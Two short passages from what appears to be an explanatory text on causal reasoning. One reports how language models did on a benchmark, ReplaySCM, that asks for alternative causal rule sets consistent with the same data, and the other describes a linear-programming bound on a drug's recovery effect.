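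Language models seem to be good at finding a rival to a given set of rules, meaning a different set that fits the same tables. In one version of *ReplaySCM*, they received a valid set and had to write a rival, along with an intervention that would distinguish the two. Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded in 95 percent of items with the order hidden, although it had found correct rules for only 11 percent of the same problems without help. Every item had a rival, so the result doesn't show whether a model would recognise that none exists. The two sets also gave different results under an intervention, which is easier to check than a difference that appears only in counterfactuals.

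For a problem as small as the drug example, a program can search all the possibilities using the linear programming method described earlier. It would return a range of 30 to 60 percent for the share of patients who would recover only with the drug, instead of a single number in that range.
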